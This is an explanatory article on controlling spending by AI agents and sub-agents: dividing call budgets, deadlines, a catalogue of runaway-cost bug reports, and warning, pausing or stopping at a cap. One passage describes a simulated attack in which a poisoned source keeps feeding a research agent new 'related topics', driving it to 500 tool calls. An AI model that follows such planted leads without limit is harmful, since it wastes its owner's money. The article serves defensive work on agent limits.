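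A compromise is to hand out small shares and refill them on request. With shares of ten, using all 100 calls takes ten handouts, and at most ten calls are lost if a sub-agent disappears. Shares of two reduce that maximum loss to two calls but require 50 handouts. Zhu and Wang's design allows such refills while the agents are connected. During a network failure, each sub-agent can still use what remains of its share.

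The best choice depends largely on where the paid calls leave the system. If all the sub-agents run on the researcher's machines and send their calls through one gateway, a shared balance there is probably best. Dividing the budget wouldn't help a sub-agent that can't reach the gateway, because it couldn't make a paid call anyway. The translation company's agent makes its calls from other machines, so the researcher should give it a fixed share in advance and count all of it as spent until reliable evidence shows that some is left.

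### A deadline does not need dividing

Time, however, does not have to be divided among sub-agents that run in parallel. If the coordinator has an hour, ending at 13:00, it can tell all five sub-agents to stop at 13:00 instead of giving each of them 12 minutes, because one agent's use of the hour does not reduce the time available to the others.

Both frameworks treat time this way. *Agent Contracts* keeps a contract's duration separate from the resources that must be summed across agents. Zhu and Wang attach an expiry time to each share as a condition of use. A shared deadline also still works during a network failure, because each agent can read its own clock without knowing what the others have done.

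Copying a duration is less safe than copying a deadline. *Agent Contracts* measures the duration of a contract from the moment it starts. If the coordinator starts at 12:00 with 60 minutes and gives a sub-agent the same 60 minutes at 12:40, the sub-agent could work until 13:40. The rule about sums would not catch this, because it does not cover the duration. The coordinator should instead apply

sub-agent's duration ≤ coordinator's deadline − sub-agent's start time

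which here allows 20 minutes.

Durations do add up when sub-agents have to wait for one another. Suppose three search agents work in parallel for 25 minutes, the translation agent then needs 20, and the coordinator takes 15 to write the survey. The task lasts

25 + 20 + 15 = 60 minutes

and the three searches count only once. If the searches ran one after another, the task would take 110 minutes. A coordinator planning its hour therefore has to divide the time among the stages of the work, while the agents within a stage can share it.

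Computing time is 110 minutes in both cases, because every agent's working time counts towards it. *Agent Contracts* accordingly lists computing time among the resources the coordinator must divide, along with calls and money. Rate limits need dividing too. If the researcher wants to send a database no more than two calls a minute, five sub-agents cannot each have a limit of two, because the database could then receive ten.

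A deadline also can't show whether an unanswered call failed. If a sub-agent sends a paid call at 12:59 and hears nothing back, the database may still carry it out after the 13:00 deadline. Zhu and Wang's design therefore keeps the call charged after the deadline, as it would after any other timeout.

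## Gaps between a stated budget and what an agent does

Most of the failures described so far come from proofs, models or laboratory tests. Bug reports show which ones users run into. Khan's *Token Budgets* lists 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and April 2026 in which users of agent software reported spending more than they intended.

### Sixty-three overruns

Khan searched 21 open-source projects on GitHub for reports containing terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". He kept 110 of the 167 candidate reports, each of which stated a loss, described how the failure happened or included an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers. The 110 consist of the 63 overruns, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget control, 14 requests for such a control, and five mixed cases.

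A second person independently sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests, and agreed with Khan 89% of the time. That agreement rate doesn't apply to the figure of 63, which comes from a separate grouping that Khan made himself. The figure is also approximate, because he warns that the line between an overrun and a feature request is the hardest to draw.

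He also sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that were hard to see or measure | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

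The order of causes is tentative because the two raters agreed only moderately on them, scoring 0.44 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reliably identified only hidden costs and media, so another rater might not put retry loops first.

One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which accounts for most of the catalogue's total. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because the feature that shortens long conversations ran in a loop. In another project, a component that monitors the agent's work sent up to two million tokens in a single call.

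Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two of the report. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. That is partly a result of his method, because a prevented overrun would rarely produce a bug report.

The catalogue has other biases. Khan chose projects partly because they had budget problems, so the reports can't show what share of agents overspend. He included only English-language projects with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and excluded closed products such as Cursor. Companies may keep their largest losses private, and users may not bother to report small ones.

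To check whether his search had created the pattern, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget-related keywords. He found possible cases in 12 of them, with the same main causes. This makes it less likely that the problem is confined to a few badly written frameworks, but Khan coded these cases alone and had the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63 he found there. (That this number matches the main catalogue is a coincidence.)

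### Five frameworks and a two-cent cap

Khan then recreated a retry loop from the catalogue and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, with a budget of two cents. He tested five existing set-ups:

| Set-up | What it limits |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps (20) |
| CrewAI | Iterations (5) |
| AutoGen | Turns (4) |
| LangGraph with a cost monitor | Money, checked after each call |
| LiteLLM | Money, checked after each call |

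The 30 LiteLLM overruns mentioned in the section on gateways come from this test. Each of the other four set-ups also exceeded two cents in all 30 of its runs, but Khan's own software never did. The runs were nearly identical, as in his race experiment, so they amount to roughly one observation per set-up.

The five failures differ in importance. The two set-ups that track money let one call too many through, which matters a lot with a two-cent cap but very little with a $20 one. The other three would be unreliable with any budget because the price of a step varies. In a test with a cap of about half a cent, limits of this kind overshot by up to 1,395% of the cap, or roughly 7.5 cents. These limits were never designed to control spending, but Khan included them because the catalogue shows developers using them that way.

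### One message and seven hours of work

A limit that works as designed can still fail if it counts something other than what the owner wants to protect. Suppose the researcher lets the coordinator send ten messages to the translation agent. A request to translate one abstract uses one message, and so does a request to translate 40 papers. If each paper takes ten minutes, the second request keeps the translation agent busy for almost seven hours. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that one simple request can set off tens or hundreds of operations, even without an attacker.

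Gateways can have the same problem. Microsoft's *TokenOps* points out that most of them handle each request separately and identify it by an API key, while an agent's run may include retries, sub-agents and a hand-off to another service. The article recommends tagging every call with the run it belongs to. The gateway can then add up the cost of the whole literature survey, which it can't do if its only record is of 300 separate requests from the same key.

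Rate limits are especially weak against a slow retry loop. Suppose an agent has a limit of two calls a minute and no other budget. On Friday at 18:00 a database starts returning an error, and the agent tries again once a minute until somebody looks at it on Monday at 09:00. At five cents a call, it spends

63 hours × 60 calls × $0.05 = $189

without ever using more than half its rate limit. A quota of 100 calls would have stopped the loop after $5, and a one-hour deadline after $3.

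A loop breaker, which stops an agent that keeps repeating itself, could act sooner still. A rule that allows three failures in a row would end this loop after 15 cents. A breaker that checks for identical requests will miss the loop if the agent rewords its search each time, so it is safer to count failures for each database or each step of the task. The total quota is still necessary for loops in which every call succeeds but brings the task no closer to completion.

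### Why the hundredth call costs more than the first

Even a limit on the number of calls to a language model says little about the bill, because an agent's software usually resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose the first call contains 2,000 model tokens of instructions, and every later call adds 1,000 tokens of earlier answers and search results. Call number *k* then contains

2,000 + 1,000 × (*k* − 1)

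input tokens, and *n* calls contain in total

500*n*² + 1,500*n*

At $2 per million input tokens, and ignoring the price of the answers, the cost grows like this:

| Calls | Input tokens in the last call | Total input tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 | $0.13 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 | $0.46 |
| 50 | 51,000 | 1,325,000 | $2.65 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 5,150,000 | $10.30 |

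Making 100 calls costs 79 times as much as making 10, and the last 50 calls account for about three quarters of the bill. Providers often charge less for text they have stored from earlier requests, which lowers the total, but the total still grows faster than the number of calls.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, gives a steeper example, quoted by SC Media, in which the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the rise is steady, the 100-turn session costs about $25, compared with $0.10 if every turn cost as much as the first. Twenty such sessions would cost about $500, although no single request looks unusual.

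An owner can slow this growth by having the software replace old parts of the conversation with a summary. Summarizing can also become expensive, as it did with the looping bug in Claude Code, so summary calls should count against the budget like any others.

### A source that never runs out of topics

In September 2026, Forcepoint simulated an attack on a research agent that was instructed to follow related topics. The agent looked up a topic in a source that an attacker had poisoned, and each result listed more "related topics" to follow. According to SC Media, an agent without a call budget or a limit on how deep it could follow these topics made 500 tool calls at a cost of $10. A second agent had both limits and a circuit breaker that stops a run when the number of new tasks grows too quickly. It made one call at a cost of $0.02.

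Forcepoint simulated both the tool and its charges. It set the price at two cents a call and stopped the unprotected run at 500 calls, which fixed the total at $10. Jyotika Singh, who ran the demonstration, said the cost could rise much further without the 500-call cap. Forcepoint had not seen this attack in the real world.

Calls multiply here much as they do when agents keep delegating to sub-agents. If every result names ten more topics and the agent follows them all, four levels of searching take

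1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls

A limit of three levels reduces this to 111, still more than the researcher's 100. With a budget of 100 calls and no other limit, the agent in the demonstration would have spent $2.

It is harder to tell how a circuit breaker would affect honest work. A good review article may cite 200 papers, and an agent that follows its references creates new tasks as quickly as one that has encountered a poisoned source. Since the protected agent stopped after a single call, the demonstration doesn't show how much legitimate research it could have completed. For a literature survey, the researcher might let the coordinator collect any number of references but require it to choose, say, the 20 most relevant before it makes more paid calls.

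### How widespread the problem is

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. SC Media reports that unbounded consumption, OWASP's term for a lack of proper limits on resources, rose from tenth place in the 2025 list to sixth. Besides runaway agents, the category covers attackers who use a stolen API key to run up a bill and those who send enough queries to train a copy of the model on the answers.

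The ranking reflects judgement as well as data. According to its announcement, OWASP tested practitioners' views against thousands of real incidents. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first despite relatively few recorded incidents. Sixth place therefore shows that specialists take overspending more seriously than they did a year earlier, but it does not show how often overspending happens.

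Between 27 August and 5 September, Cognizant, which sells a product for controlling AI costs, surveyed 250 senior managers responsible for technology spending at companies in the US, the UK or India with annual revenue of at least $500 million (Cognizant, 2026). Of these managers, 97% said that at least one agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity, though a session that cost slightly more than planned would count. A smaller share, 36%, reported a material effect on budgets or operations.

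In Cognizant's survey, only 32% of managers said their companies had loop breakers, the least common safeguard, and 46% said they had defined when a person should step in for most of their workflows. Cognizant published no session records to check these answers against. If the 32% is roughly right, many large companies lack a direct defence against loops, which may be the most common cause in Khan's catalogue.

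### What happens at the limit

Suppose the gateway refuses the coordinator's 101st paid call. This prevents further call charges, but the coordinator may have notes on 60 papers and no survey. The refusal may also interrupt an operation that takes several calls. For example, if the coordinator has reserved a paid database session and the gateway blocks every further request, the coordinator can't send the call that releases the reservation, and the database may keep charging.

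At 100 calls, the gateway could refuse new searches but still permit calls that cancel, save or release something, using a reserve like the one Chen and colleagues keep for interrupted steps. It can do little about a call already sent, which may finish after the limit is reached and has to count against the budget until its outcome is known. If the coordinator has to complete several steps, such as paying for a document and then downloading it, the gateway should reserve all the calls before the first step so that the budget can't run out in between.

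*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) goes further, treating a run that spends its whole budget and leaves no usable output as a policy violation, even if it never exceeded the cap. The system it describes lets an agent research and plan freely while costs are low. Once spending becomes substantial and the agent has saved nothing, the system allows only actions that lead to a draft, a checkpoint or some other partial result. The researcher would then have an outline to work from if the budget ran out.

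In the evaluation, this system eliminated the observed cases in which an agent exhausted its budget without producing any output. It intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of tasks. Both percentages also cover the system's rules on data access, approval and delegation, so they don't isolate the effect of the budget rule. An agent could also satisfy a crude version of that rule by saving an almost empty file, because the software can check that a draft exists more easily than whether it is useful.

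The time to save comes earlier than it may seem, because writing the draft also means resending the conversation. In the example of growing history, a budget of one million input tokens covers 43 calls, which use 989,000. A warning at 95% of the budget would arrive only after the 43rd call, with 11,000 tokens left, and the next call would need 45,000. A warning at 80% would arrive after the 39th and leave room for four more. A simple rule is to allow another search only if

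spent + cost of the search + cost of saving afterwards ≤ ceiling

where both costs are cautious estimates.

A shared budget also forces a choice about which task to stop. Suppose a department has $30 left this month and three unfinished tasks that need $10, $15 and $25. It can finish the two cheaper ones, or only the most expensive, which may be the one with a legal deadline. Funding requests in the order they arrive avoids the decision but favours an agent stuck in a loop, because that agent makes the most requests. Stopping the newest task first protects money already spent on older tasks, but it also protects an old task that will never finish. Choosing the task with the most value per dollar needed to finish it relies on forecasts of remaining cost, which agents make badly. No general rule settles this, so the owner should rank the tasks before the money runs out, and each task should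 keep its own cap.

### Choosing the size of a limit

Owners can base a limit on records of earlier runs. They first let the agent work under a high emergency cap and log how much each successful run uses. They then set the limit at a chosen percentile of that usage. A limit at the 95th percentile would have stopped about one in twenty of the runs that succeeded.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the price of a call and the value of a finished task. Suppose the log contains 1,000 successful surveys and ten runs that looped until the emergency cap stopped them:

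| Limit | Successful runs stopped | Share of all stopped runs that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 80 calls (95th percentile) | 50 | 50 of 60 |
| 120 calls (99th percentile) | 10 | 10 of 20 |

Raising the limit from 80 to 120 lets 60 runs make up to 40 more calls each. At ten cents a call, that costs at most $240 and produces 40 more finished surveys, or $6 each. The lower limit would have stopped those 40 runs after the owner had spent $8 on each. The higher limit is clearly better here, but by the same calculation the lower one would be better if looping runs were as common as successful ones.

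Several limits together stop more runs than any one of them. If an owner sets separate limits on calls, model tokens and time, each at the 95th percentile, between 5% and 15% of successful runs will hit at least one. The share is near 5% if the same long runs exceed all three. Sub-agents add to the problem. With five sub-agents that each have a 5% chance of being cut off, and assuming that these chances are independent, the chance that at least one stops early is

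1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

which is a reason to give them a common reserve.

A small log can be misleading, because even the longest of 20 successful runs has a 36% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile. Reducing that chance to under 5% takes 59 runs. The owner should also start a new log after changing the model and keep separate logs for different kinds of task, since a limit based mostly on short translations would be too low for literature surveys.

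A limit distorts the log that the owner would use to set the next one. No successful run can use more than the limit allows, so the 95th percentile of successful runs in the new log will be lower than the old limit. An owner who resets the limit to that percentile each month cuts off another 5% of the remaining successful runs each time, and after five rounds the limit stops 23% of the runs that would have succeeded without one. The owner can avoid this by logging stopped runs as needing at least as much as they had used, or by occasionally letting a sample of runs continue past the limit.

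### Warning, pausing or stopping

An agent that reaches a limit does not have to lose its work at once. One commercial product, from the company Portal26, slows agents down as they approach a cap and can pause or stop those that exceed it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April. Slowing an agent gives people more time to notice a problem, but each call costs as much as before. The other responses compare as follows:

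| Response | Limits spending if nobody is watching | Effect on the task | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No | Continues | Early notice, while there is still budget to save a draft |
| Pause for approval | Yes | Waits, and may miss its deadline | Valuable work that can resume later |
| Stop | Yes | Ends, possibly unfinished | Loops, attacks and firm spending limits |

A warning helps only if the agent or its owner responds. A pause is better when the cap may have been too low, provided the software saves the agent's state. But if the coordinator pauses at midnight and the researcher doesn't read the request until nine, the one-hour deadline will have passed. Every pause therefore needs its own time limit, after which the software saves what it can and ends the run.

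Approval also takes people's time. An organisation that runs 1,000 tasks a day with limits at the 95th percentile will receive about 50 requests a day from runs that would have succeeded, which take two and a half hours to review at three minutes each. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) warns that a large group of agents can generate more requests than people can properly review, and that hurried reviewers may approve them without real scrutiny. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the arithmetic supports the concern. In the example with a limit of 80 calls, five out of six interruptions were false alarms, so a reviewer who approved every request would usually be right but would let every loop continue.

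Owners who face such interruptions every day have a reason to raise the cap permanently. Doubling a limit of 100 calls three times raises it to 800, which lets a looping agent waste eight times as many calls. Extending the budget by a fixed amount for one run only is safer. The request should show how much of the budget the agent has used, what it has saved and what it would do with the extra calls. If the coordinator asks for 20 more calls to translate ten papers it has already found, the researcher can judge whether they are worth the price. If its last 15 calls all returned the same error, the gateway should stop the run without asking the researcher.
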